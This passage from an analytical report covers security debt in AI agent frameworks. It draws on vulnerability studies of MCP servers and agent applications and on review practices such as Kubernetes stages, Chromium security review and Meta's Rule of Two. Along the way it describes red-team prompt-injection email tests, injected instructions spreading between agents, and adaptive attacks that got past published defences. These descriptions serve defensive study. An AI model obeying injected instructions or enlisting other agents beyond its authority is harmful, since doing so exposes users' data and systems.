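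The decision to launch dots was less clear-cut. Automated attackers had sent them 16,600 malicious emails across 100 simulated inboxes, and none succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses, and OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user for confirmation. It then launched the product while still fixing known vulnerabilities, reasoning that most attacks needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. This left security debt, and users who gave their dots broad permission to act alone faced the most risk. OpenAI disclosed the problem, but only in an appendix to a long technical document.

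## What the cases share and what vulnerability records show

OpenAI launched dots with weaknesses it already knew about, but in many of the earlier cases an outsider found the gap after release. The table compares twelve features. "By" marks a feature whose exact release date is uncertain.

| Feature | Released | First protection | On by default? | Lag | Who found the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
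| Office macros | By 1995 | Warning that users could click past | Blocked by default from July 2022 | Almost 27 years to the block | Virus writers |
| LangChain's PALChain | By July 2023 | Blocklist, by October 2023 | Opt-in required from 2024 | About a year from first CVE to opt-in | Outside researchers |
| Langflow's automatic login | By 2024 | Optional login, by 2024 | From October 2026 | At least 21 months to the safe default | Developers knew of it |
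| MCP remote connections | November 2024 | Authorization framework, March 2025 | No | 121 days | Visible in the first specification |
| LangGraph checkpoint loading | By November 2025 | Allowlist, March 2026 | No | At least 106 days | Check Point and others |
| Microsoft Agent Framework checkpoints | Preview | Restricted loading | Yes | None after general release | Check Point |
| A2A messaging | April 2025 | Authentication at launch, signed cards in March 2026 | Signing is optional | None for authentication, 11 months for signing | Google planned for it |
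| ServiceNow agent discovery | By 2025 | Settings for administrators | No | Still open when AppOmni reported it | AppOmni |
| Moltbook's database | January 2026 | Access rules, February 2026 | Yes | About four days | Wiz and Jameson O'Reilly |
| AutoGen Studio's MCP channel | Pre-release | Login check, March 2026 | Yes | None in stable releases | Microsoft |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Memory left out at launch | Yes | None | OpenAI |
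| Claude Code | February 2025 | Approval prompts at launch, sandbox in October 2025 | Prompts were | None for prompts, eight months for the sandbox | Anthropic planned for it |

Averaging these lags would make little sense. The features are not a fair sample, since most attracted attention because somebody exposed a gap or a company explained its precautions. The lag also depends on which protection counts. Langflow's developers had built a login by 2024, but the official packages did not turn it on by default until October 2026, which is the date that matters for anyone who never changes the settings.

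### What recurs and what differs

Langflow's automatic login, MCP's local servers and AutoGen Studio's channel all began on a single user's computer and relied on strangers being unable to reach them. The code still relied on that assumption after people put Langflow on public servers, application developers let outsiders influence MCP configurations, and browsing agents loaded strangers' web pages on developers' machines.

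Most of the flaws are also types that web developers have known about for decades, such as database injection in LangGraph and missing ownership checks in Langflow. Prompt injection gave attackers a new way to exploit some of them, but the fixes were often ordinary.

Maintainers also passed much of the remaining work to whoever deployed the software. LangChain made the sandbox its users' responsibility. Shen and colleagues quote a Langflow developer who took a similar view of CVE-2024-42835, a flaw that let attackers run Python code. The developer argued that administrators must not let any client run code, because there are too many ways to escape even a sandbox. But Langflow's automatic login made every visitor an administrator. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, found that OpenClaw never enforced isolation itself either. The strength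 of the isolation depended entirely on how each operator had configured the container software.

The cases differ most in how quickly a fix could reach users. Moltbook protected everyone within three hours, whereas IBM has to wait for each Langflow operator to update.

Companies also disagree about which security gaps are faults. LangGraph's maintainers accepted that unsafe loading needed a fix, while ServiceNow said its agents were behaving as intended. This affects public vulnerability records, because a vendor is unlikely to request a CVE for behavior it considers intended.

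### 221 vulnerabilities in 50 applications

A dozen cases cannot show how common these patterns are. Shen and colleagues, at Fudan University, took the 50 agent applications with the most stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub and collected their vulnerabilities from the CVE database, GitHub advisories and public bug reports. They found 221 flaws, with a mean severity of 7.89 out of 10. Code injection was the most common type (48), followed by path traversal (39) and weak authentication or authorization (35). The average probably overstates the severity of a typical flaw, because popular applications attract more researchers and people may not bother to report minor flaws.

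The researchers classed 82 of the flaws (37.1%) as specific to agents because exploiting them involved the prompts, the model or the documents an application retrieves for it. The most common cause of all, behind 52 flaws, was that an application passed the model's output to a tool without adequate checks.

When developers mitigated a flaw, they usually did so quickly, with a median of 11 days. That figure excludes the 62 flaws that had not been mitigated. If those are included as unresolved, the median for all 221 is between 11 and 50 days.

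A quick fix may also fail, as the outcomes show.

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities | Share of all 221 |
|---|---|---|
| No longer exploitable | 104 | 47.1% |
| Safe only if the user configures it correctly | 12 | 5.4% |
| Still exploitable after a fix | 43 | 19.5% |
| No mitigation | 62 | 28.1% |

Shen and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, so 116 of 159 attempted fixes (73%) worked. The 43 failed fixes and 62 untouched flaws add up to 105, or 47.5% of the total. Adding the 12 flaws that depend on users' settings would raise the share without a dependable fix to 52.9%.

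Input filtering failed in PALChain, but overall it fails about as often as the average fix. Developers used it 93 times, and 24 of those attempts failed because the filter was incomplete. That is roughly 26%, compared with 27% (43 failures) for all attempted fixes. A filter can work well when valid input has a narrow form, such as the name of a file in one folder. Some filters counted as successes may still fail later, when somebody finds a way around them.

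The failures cluster where a model's output reaches a tool. Of the 52 flaws of this kind in the sample, 24 (46%) had a failed fix, compared with 19 (11%) of the other 169. Warnings also did badly. In 17 of the 43 failures, developers had only published a notice or moved the code to an experimental package, as LangChain did with PALChain. Developers tried isolation only twice, too few cases to show whether it would have done better.

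### Familiar flaws and missing labels

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned AI-related components. They found no new class of weakness in the code. The most frequent weakness was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each.

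This method makes new kinds of flaw hard to find because each advisory takes its label from an existing catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Someone who reported a new kind would probably file it under the closest existing label. Still, the cases in LangGraph, Langflow and CrewAI also suggest that the flaws are mostly of known kinds, and developers can look for most of them with methods they already have.

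GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues labelled 100 of them by hand. They used a list of ten risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They applied "supply chain", which covers risks from outside components, to 44 advisories, "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than it should have, to 20, and "prompt injection" to 18. The supply chain figure is the least informative, since most advisories in a package database concern components that other people build on.

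In seven advisories, prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency occurred together. An attacker could influence the model, the application trusted its output, and the tool had enough power to do harm. A developer who sees only the label "command injection" will look for the faulty line of code and may never ask whether the agent needed that tool.

Relatively few flaws in AI software depend on the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 2,888 records for 230 open-source AI components and found 41 flaws, or 1.4%, that an attacker could exploit only if the model was involved. This is much lower than the 37.1% that Shen and colleagues classed as agent-specific, but the two studies counted different things. Ma and colleagues covered all kinds of AI software, including libraries for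 running models, and excluded any case without clear evidence. Shen and colleagues studied only agent applications and also counted flaws in how they retrieve documents.

Of these 41 flaws, 21 were rated critical. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or expressions that the model had written, as PALChain did. When Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to fix the flaws, the agents often produced a patch that passed the security test or the functional test but not both. LangChain's developers had faced the same conflict when they tried to make PALChain safe without defeating its purpose.

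### What surveys of MCP servers find

Researchers have both searched the vulnerability databases for MCP flaws and tested MCP servers directly, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database for records up to February 2026 and got 119 results. Many were unrelated to AI, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. After they removed those results, along with duplicates and incomplete records, 24 remained. Of these, 21 were high or critical in severity, and 18 involved a failure to check input properly.

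In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, also up to February. They got 116 results and kept 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers. He and colleagues had 24 flaws, of which 11 were in servers and the rest in clients and SDKs. The two teams started with almost the same number of results, but their server counts differ by a factor of about three, probably because they used different rules for deciding which records to keep.

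Shi and colleagues then read the public bug reports of 100 MCP server projects and found 18 more flaws. A search of the database alone would have missed these, which make up about a third of the 53 flaws they found in total. Maintainers took 37.3 days on average to fix a flaw, and 4 of the 41 fixes the researchers examined did not work. The flaws without a fix had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

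Dates are unreliable too. In the dataset from He and colleagues, 14 of the 24 flaws appear in January 2025 because many source records gave only a year, which the researchers' software converted to 1 January. They warn readers about this, but the monthly chart on its own appears to show a burst of disclosures that never happened.

Direct testing finds far more flaws. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tested 273 open-source MCP servers by checking whether each tool behaved as described. For example, a tool described as reading files in one folder should refuse a path that leads elsewhere. They verified 253 bugs in 118 of the servers (43%). Some flaws reported in 2026 also let outsiders reach an agent's tools without passing the model's safety checks, so each tool needs checks in its own code.

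Tests of live servers show how few flaws become CVEs. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 remote servers, 40.55% of which required no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer-management records. They then examined 119 servers that used OAuth for sign-in and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Their disclosures led to nine CVEs. One CVE can cover several flaws, and some owners may not have requested one after fixing a service that only they run.

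In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable flaws. When the paper was written, 19 were public and 49 were under embargo while maintainers prepared fixes, so a public count would have missed most of the known flaws.

Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Those servers were not necessarily open to everyone, because a server can use another kind of login, such as an access key. Among the servers Zhou and colleagues found, about 70% lacked OAuth, but many of those used keys.

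Padilla confirmed 464 of these servers in one round, and 41.6% of them were gone about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly without a security review, though some may have been experiments that had ended. Either way, a flaw in a server that exists for three days is unlikely to enter any vulnerability database.

### Flaws without a CVE

Some flaws have a public advisory but no CVE, so a company that checks its software only against CVEs would miss them. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analysed 1,352 advisories from the first half of 2026 for packages on PyPI. Of the 347 that concerned AI tools, 69 (20%) had no CVE, compared with 10% for other packages. Safety, which published the analysis, sells a database that includes advisories without CVEs, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap, but anyone can check the count against GitHub's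 public data.

Other flaws have neither an advisory nor a CVE. Microsoft issued no CVE for the rewind flaw in its preview, and Cloudflare's policy ruled out both an advisory and a CVE for the flaws that Check Point reported.

Vulnerability records cover unsafe defaults especially inconsistently. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), by researchers at a company that sells security for coding agents, cites an overly permissive list of pre-approved commands in Claude Code that let the agent read files and send data over the network without authorization. The problem was assigned CVE-2025-55284, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4. A comparison based on CVEs would make Anthropic look worse than ServiceNow because Anthropic recorded its mistake.

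### When one project dominates the count

AI tools made up 16% of Costa's advisories in January 2026 and 34% in June. But one agent framework, PraisonAI, accounted for 120 of the 347 AI advisories, including 38 published on one day. Many of them followed the same detailed format, which suggests that somebody had audited the code systematically. Costa could not tell whether that auditor had used AI.

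Even without PraisonAI, the number of AI advisories rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, spread across 20 projects, so PraisonAI does not account for all of the growth. However, Costa reports only a count here, not a share of all advisories, so the result does not show how much faster advisories grew for AI tools than for other Python packages once PraisonAI is excluded.

The number of advisories alone isn't a reliable measure of a package's safety. LangChain and its related packages had six in the same period, compared with 120 for PraisonAI. But PraisonAI's maintainers had published a fixed version for all 120, and an audit of every file leaves fewer vulnerabilities undiscovered. Counts also omit severity. About 71% of the AI advisories were high or critical, compared with 45% of the rest. Only 3% of the 29 advisories for aiohttp, a popular networking package, were that severe.

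OpenClaw, which is not a Python package, had even more. Its developer first released it under another name in November 2025, and it became famous in late January 2026. Between 31 January and 15 April, people filed 470 advisories against it, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. The first 73 came from one coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in 12 days, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more arrived by mid-April. A sudden increase in attention explains the start of this wave much better than a sudden decline in code quality. Few advisories appeared in OpenClaw's first two months, probably because few researchers were studying it.

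### The surge of 2026

CVE records have increased across all software, not just agent frameworks. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026 in *SoK*, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A framework whose CVEs doubled over that period would have roughly matched the overall increase.

AI-assisted discovery is a likely cause, but its full share is unknown because most records do not name the tool that found the flaw. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 records credited an AI system, under 3% of the 2026 total, compared with 268 in the whole of 2025. Less direct evidence also points to AI. Lbath and colleagues found that people and teams with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% the year before, which suggests that finding flaws now takes less experience.

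Vendors and software projects also seem to be searching their own code much harder. The records they issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties such as bug bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. Six organisations accounted for two thirds of the increase, so the total can shift a great deal when a few large organisations change how they search for or report flaws.

### Debt growing, found or repaid

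Suppose two frameworks each publish and fix 30 flaws in a year, while developers introduce 50 new flaws in the first and 10 in the second. The first ends the year with 20 more flaws than it started with and the second with 20 fewer, although their advisory counts are identical. If the maintainers of a third framework publish 30 flaws, fix none and introduce none, its debt stays the same, but attackers can now read about those flaws.

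An advisory count therefore cannot show whether security debt is growing, being discovered or being repaid, though other data could help.

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers are adding debt | Most flaws date from recent versions, and new code contains more of them per line than earlier code did at the same age |
| Researchers are finding old debt | Most flaws date from old versions, and the count rises with the time and money spent searching |
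| Maintainers are repaying debt | Fixes hold up when tested, operators install them, and equal effort finds fewer flaws each year |

Lbath and colleagues have some evidence that researchers are finding old debt in software in general. From July to October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. But Lbath and colleagues knew the age of only 2% to 3% of the flaws outside the Linux kernel. Their result is also weak evidence about agent frameworks, most of which are a few years old, except where they rely on older libraries, as CrewAI did for reading PDFs. To separate new debt from old in a young framework, researchers would have to trace each flaw to the version that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

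The evidence on whether projects repay this debt is mixed. Costa checked 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories, and 96% listed a fixed version. In Shifat and colleagues' sample, about 80% had a fix when the researchers collected the data. Shen and colleagues checked whether attackers could still exploit each flaw and found that only 73% of attempted fixes worked. Their study included bug reports that never became advisories. A fixed version number is good evidence that a maintainer responded, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is gone.

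Finding flaws faster does little good if maintainers cannot keep up. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so most vendors in the sample were meeting the deadline despite the surge. But outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the issues that finders reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those in smaller, curated sets. Some bulk reports may be trivial or wrong, and others have had little time to be resolved, so the true backlog is smaller than these figures suggest. They are still the clearest sign that security debt from known but unfixed flaws could be building up, and volunteer maintainers of agent frameworks are poorly placed to clear it.

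Duplicate reports could help estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 20 flaws, another working separately finds 30, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 30 ÷ 10, or 60. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 20 are left. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first, and two teams that use the same AI model may overlap even more. The method would also require maintainers to publish duplicate reports, which they now often close without comment.

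The last missing figure is how many operators have installed each fix. Even after a maintainer repairs the code, the debt remains on each server until its operator updates. Package indexes can show how often people download each version, but not which version is running. Scans of public servers can sometimes identify the running version, but they miss agents inside company networks, where an attacker may need only an email or a shared document to reach an unpatched flaw.

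## Release and review processes that could keep pace

Operators may be slow to install fixes, so developers can prevent a lot of harm by catching a missing login or an unsafe loader before a feature ships. Two large open-source projects, Kubernetes and Chromium, publish detailed rules for doing this. Kubernetes runs applications in containers across many machines, and Chromium is the code behind Google's Chrome browser and ChromeOS. Both projects release new versions several times a year, so their reviews have to fit a faster schedule than the final review in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle.

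### Feature stages in Kubernetes

A developer who wants to add a feature to Kubernetes writes a design document called a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP). The feature then usually goes through three stages. In alpha, it is off unless an administrator turns it on. In beta, it is usually on, but an administrator can turn it off. At general availability, it normally can no longer be turned off.

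Since version 1.34, Kubernetes has required developers to finish a feature's security, monitoring and tests, and resolve every gap they know of, before turning it on by default. *KEP-5241* (2025) explains that it is unrealistic to expect everyone to follow the release stage of every feature. The distinction that matters in practice is whether a feature is already on or an administrator has to turn it on. Developers who extend a feature that is already on must put the addition behind its own switch and take it through the stages separately, so that an administrator can turn it off without losing the part that existing applications use.

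Langflow's automatic login would have failed this test, because its developers knew it was unsafe outside development. They could still have offered it as an option for people working alone on a laptop. The official packages would then have had the safe default from the start.

Langflow's developers probably didn't realise that the server would accept new code from visitors to public flows, so a rule about known gaps wouldn't have helped. Someone other than the feature's developers has to look for gaps like this.

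### Production readiness review

Kubernetes developers used to set the release criteria for their own features, and they could overlook what the people running Kubernetes would need. *KEP-1194* (2019) therefore proposed a production readiness review. A feature's developers answer a questionnaire about how administrators can monitor the feature, whether it will work on large systems, and how to turn it off if it causes trouble. Both the group responsible for that part of Kubernetes and a reviewer from a central team must approve the answers. An automated check stops features from advancing without the central reviewer's approval.

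At first the project only required authors to answer the questions. John Belamaric, one of the review's founders, announced in *Production readiness policy lazy consensus* (2020) that features would also need approval from version 1.21 onwards. Elana Hashman, a contributor at Red Hat, objected that every proposal would now depend on three people, and that many of the colleagues she had asked knew nothing about the change. Belamaric did not expect a serious bottleneck but offered to relax enforcement until the project had discussed it.

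The shortage of reviewers lasted. Belamaric (2023), in *PRR Soft Freeze Today (and what that means)*, described a small team facing about 80 proposals per release. The team guaranteed a review only to authors who had answered the questions by an early deadline, and trainee reviewers started making the first pass. Two years later the team was still "relatively small", according to Belamaric (2025), in *What is PRR Freeze coming up next week?*

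The early deadline has since become stricter. Under the rules in *Kubernetes v1.35* (Hagen, 2025), the release team removes any feature that misses the deadline unless its authors obtain an exception. The counts below come from *v1.35 PRR Freeze in Effect* (Das, 2025), *v1.36 PRR Freeze in Effect* (Michielsen, 2026) and *v1.37 PRR Freeze in Effect* (Swain, 2026).

| Kubernetes version | Features proposed | Still on track after the deadline | Removed at the deadline |
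|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 1.36 | 103 | 93 | 6 |
| 1.37 | 106 | 93 | 7 |

These removals show that the project enforces its deadline, but they are weak evidence about safety. To meet the deadline, authors need only complete the questionnaire, update the proposal's release details and name a reviewer. The drop after version 1.35 may just mean that authors learned to do the paperwork on time.

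The best evidence that the review helps comes from Wojciech Tyczynski, who led the reviewers. In Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2023), he said that many of the original problems were going away simply because authors had to think through the questions. Reviewers still found gaps, but first drafts were better than they had been a couple of years earlier. This is his impression of a process he helped create, and he gave no figures. But it is plausible, and a questionnaire takes little effort, so a small agent framework could reasonably start with one.

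The review covers a feature's design, while other contributors review the code. It also concentrates on reliability, so an agent framework's developers would need to write their own security questions, such as which login check covers the feature, whose permissions it uses, and what it saves and logs. The first question might have led AutoGen Studio's developers to notice that their new channel skipped the general login check. Langflow's developers would need to answer separately for automatic login on and off, since the ownership check was missing only when automatic login was off.

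### Security review in Chromium

In ChromeOS, nearly every feature needs a security review, according to Chromium's *ChromeOS security review HOWTO*. Developers supply a design document with a security section and request a review. A member of the security team then approves the feature or returns it with questions. Developers may not approve their own feature, even if they consider it trivial.

Every four weeks, ChromeOS developers create a release branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version. A feature that will be on by default needs approval before they create the branch. A feature behind a switch can ship without approval, but needs it before anyone turns the switch on by default. Kubernetes separates alpha and beta features in much the same way.

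Reviewers can hold up a feature by withholding approval, but if they and the developers cannot agree, the guide tells them to consult senior staff rather than simply reject it. Chromium's *The ChromeOS security review process* explains that many unready features can move to a later release, but some must ship in a particular version, for example because a new device depends on them. Reviewers probably have less influence over those.

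The security review process in Chromium's *Chrome Security Reviews* covers all launches and major changes to the Chrome browser. Security staff also read proposals early for new features that websites can use. This reading does not count as approval, but under Chromium's *"Intent to {Implement,Ship}" Security Triage*, staff can set a feature's launch flag to "No" if they have substantial concerns.

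Some of ChromeOS's review questions closely fit the agent cases. Reviewers must assume that an attacker has already broken through at least one layer of protection. LangGraph's maintainers considered unsafe checkpoint loading less serious because an attacker would first need write access to the store, but a ChromeOS reviewer would have assumed the attacker already had it. The guide also tells developers to make code fail closed, which CrewAI's sandbox did not do. LangChain's decision to leave the sandbox to its users conflicts with another of the guide's principles, "Don't scapegoat the user", though Chromium accepts that some choices have no safe default that suits everyone.

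ChromeOS has too few reviewers to read thousands of lines of code for every release, so they review designs instead. They can hire outside auditors for especially risky code. They aim to respond within seven days, even if only to ask for more information. Some features that change a single component qualify for a faster review.

According to an older version of the Chrome page, the browser's security team struggled to keep up with incremental changes and kept asking developers for the same information (Chromium). Agent frameworks would face this problem constantly, because they often add one tool or connection at a time. They also usually lack a staff like Google's. Even in Chromium, an outside contributor who wants a Chrome review needs a Google product manager to file the request.

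Neither ChromeOS guide counts the flaws that reviews have prevented, and the Chrome page warns that reviews won't catch every bug. In early 2026, Google used AI to find a flaw in Chrome that could have let an attacker escape part of the browser's sandbox and read local files. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

### Meta's Rule of Two

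Each feature of an agent can pass review on its own and still be dangerous in combination with the others. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives design reviewers a simple test for this. It lists three properties an agent can have:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta reasons that a serious attack on an agent normally needs a way in, something worth reaching and a way to act on it. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an unsupervised agent to provide no more than two of these within one session. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or there must be some other reliable check. Meta adapted the idea partly from a 2019 Chromium rule for ordinary code, which lets developers combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an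 unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suppose the office assistant reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with the company's private order records and shows the result to an employee. It processes text from outsiders and can access private data, but it cannot change or send anything, so it passes.

Its developers then add a payment tool. The session now has all three properties, so the assistant is no longer allowed to work unsupervised. The developers could ask a manager to approve each payment, or they could split the job so that one session reads invoices and a separate session makes payments using only an employee's typed request and the order records. Each session then has only two of the properties, so both pass.

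Finally, the developers add a long-term memory that both sessions share. The payment session can now read notes the assistant made from an invoice, so it processes outsiders' text and fails the test. The payment session's tools haven't changed, so a reviewer who looked only at the payment code could easily miss the problem.

| Design | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive access | Can act or send | May run unsupervised? |
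|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that compares invoices with orders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same assistant with a payment tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate payment session | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment session with shared memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The session that reads invoices may fail too, because it now writes to the shared memory. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" covers an agent's own stored memory. Meta's wording does not settle this. Counting memory is safer, since a saved note can affect later sessions, but then any agent that reads outside text, handles private data and remembers anything needs supervision. The developers could avoid much of the problem by labelling notes with their source and keeping notes from invoices out of the payment session.

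If the developers had chosen a manager's approval instead of two sessions, adding memory would not have changed the result, because the assistant was already under supervision. But memory would still have made the manager's job harder, because the payment request might not show that an account number came from an old invoice.

Simon Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram originally labelled any combination of two properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) pointed out that combining untrustworthy input with the power to change state can cause harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it could make changes only where they would do little damage, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed "safe"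 to "lower risk".

The clarification answers most of Willison's objection, but it makes the result depend on what a developer considers sensitive. Ayzenberg also judged which systems matter by how important they are to the agent's own user. An agent on Moltbook with no access to its owner's data could still pass an injected instruction on to other people's agents.

Willison nonetheless called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available. He cited research in which attacks tailored to each defence got past 12 published protections, most of them more than 90% of the time. The rule does not rely on a filter recognising an attack. A model that follows an injected instruction still cannot email private data if its session has no way to send anything.

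Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples rather than tests. It warns that a user may approve an action without reading the request. Few testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, so splitting the work between sessions is probably safer than asking for frequent approval. Meta also suggests letting an agent browse the web without access to internal systems, then granting that access only after the agent permanently loses the ability to communicate.

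The Rule of Two could have identified the danger in ServiceNow's agents, but only if reviewers had applied it to the whole team, since a harmless agent could enlist a powerful one. The rule also doesn't cover authority, so reviewers still have to ask on whose behalf each agent acts, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends.

### Default settings after release

Kubernetes also leaves most new beta APIs, unfinished interfaces that let other programs use it, off by default. It adopted this policy after a survey found that more than 90% of administrators left beta APIs on in live systems, against the documentation's advice. Over 30% had also turned on alpha features in at least some live systems. Kubernetes' *KEP-3136* concludes that people who want new features will find them. It describes slower adoption as desirable but accepts that developers may get less feedback.

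KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes, made the opposite choice in version 1.9 and turned on all its beta features by default. Its developers had found that these features, previously off by default, often got too little testing in real environments.

KubeVirt's approach is reasonable if developers finish the security work before beta, as Kubernetes requires. It suits agent frameworks less well when a feature runs code or accepts messages from strangers, because a mistake could expose every operator who keeps the default. Developers can get feedback on such features from a limited launch, as Anthropic did with its browser agent.

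### Testing old protections again

A new feature can also weaken a protection that used to work. Google describes code that is safe on its own but becomes vulnerable after a small, unrelated change elsewhere. Its AI tools check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, one of them critical. Google reported these figures itself and does not say how many false alarms developers handled.

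A small project could begin with ordinary automated tests. After fixing a flaw, its developers would add a test that sends the kind of request that exploited it and confirms that the software refuses. They would run the tests after every change and under every supported login setting. Such a test might have shown Langflow's developers that automatic login still let outsiders reach the code check they had just protected. Like MCP's conformance tests, these tests cover only threats somebody has already thought of.

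### Bug bounties and public advisories

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, as Microsoft did with the rewind flaw in its agent framework. It helps only if somebody can read the reports. By March 2026, a surge in reports had taken Chrome's bounty programme past its total for all of 2025. Google then changed the rules to favour flaws that its own tools were not already finding. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, adds that the team published a file of security guidance for researchers to give their AI agents, to help them find more relevant bugs.

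Google estimates that sorting one report by hand used to take 5 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer. At that rate, OpenClaw's 470 advisories would have taken 39 to 235 hours to sort, before anyone wrote a fix. A project without that much time should probably arrange help before it offers money for reports. That help could come from Akrites, a project Google helped found to give open-source maintainers a central clearinghouse for reports and an incident response team.

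Google publicly discloses every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version, including those its own staff find. If Cloudflare had followed this policy, people running their own copies of its software would have known to update. However, projects that disclose every bug look worse in vulnerability counts. Attackers can also read the advisories, as they did with Langflow, so maintainers should have a fix ready when they publish.

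Maintainers of agent frameworks should publish security advisories for any pre-release that people can still download, as well as for stable versions, because the frameworks change quickly and many people try early versions. Advisories for stable versions alone would not have helped people who used the preview of Microsoft Agent Framework or AutoGen Studio's pre-releases.

### Removing old features

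Developers can also reduce security debt by deleting features that few people need. LangChain's `load_prompt` function and LangGraph's loader for old checkpoints both needed fixes in 2026, when newer alternatives already existed.

Under Kubernetes' *KEP-1635*, a beta API must reach general availability or give way to a new beta version within nine months. Otherwise, the project announces that it will remove the API. A time limit like this helps open-source maintainers, who rarely know how many people use each feature. An API marked for removal keeps working for at least a year, and anyone who uses it sees a warning (Kubernetes, 2026).

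The drawback is that people who depend on an old feature have to change their software. Kubernetes marks a stable API for removal only when a newer stable version exists, which is fair to users but can keep a risky design in place. For LangGraph's old checkpoints, a separate conversion tool might be safer. Operators could run it once in a sandbox, so the live server would no longer need the old loader.

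### Duties from outside

Projects choose the processes above for themselves. Governments and industry groups have added requirements and advice, but only one of the measures below is a law that binds software companies in general.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU, with lighter duties for some open-source organisations | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
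| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nobody, as its guidance is voluntary for private companies | Began in February 2026 |
| OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | December 2025 |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it, through voluntary commitments | Auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

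Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. From December 2027, it will also have to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings and provide security updates. If these duties had applied earlier, a company selling a product built on Langflow would have struggled to justify leaving automatic login on. The reporting deadline would have helped Langflow's operators less, because it starts only once the manufacturer knows of an attack.

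The Act exempts people who develop free software outside any commercial activity. Foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use can count as "stewards". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face the Act's fines. A company that builds a product on a free framework has the full duties of a manufacturer and must check the components it uses. Such companies may therefore put some pressure on framework developers. Purely online services such as Moltbook would probably fall outside the Act.

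NIST, the US standards agency, is working with industry on standards for secure agents that can work together. Reviewers can already use OWASP's list of ten risks, which includes misuse of tools, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. A project could turn the list into a questionnaire like the one Kubernetes uses.

Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments could affect products such as Claude Code and Codex, depending on what the auditors examine. IBM, LangChain and ServiceNow are not among the six companies.

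### What release gates cost

Release gates can delay useful work, which may put a framework at a competitive disadvantage. LangChain's users valued how quickly it added new ideas, and OpenClaw became famous without enforcing isolation. If frameworks with these gates released features months later than their rivals, some users would probably switch and end up less safe.

The Kubernetes approach answers much of this objection because developers can release an unfinished feature as an option and delay only turning it on for everyone. Its reviews have not obviously reduced the number of features. The team had about 80 proposals per release in early 2023, and 93 were still on track for version 1.37 after its deadline. These numbers do not measure quite the same thing, and the project might have added more features without reviews.

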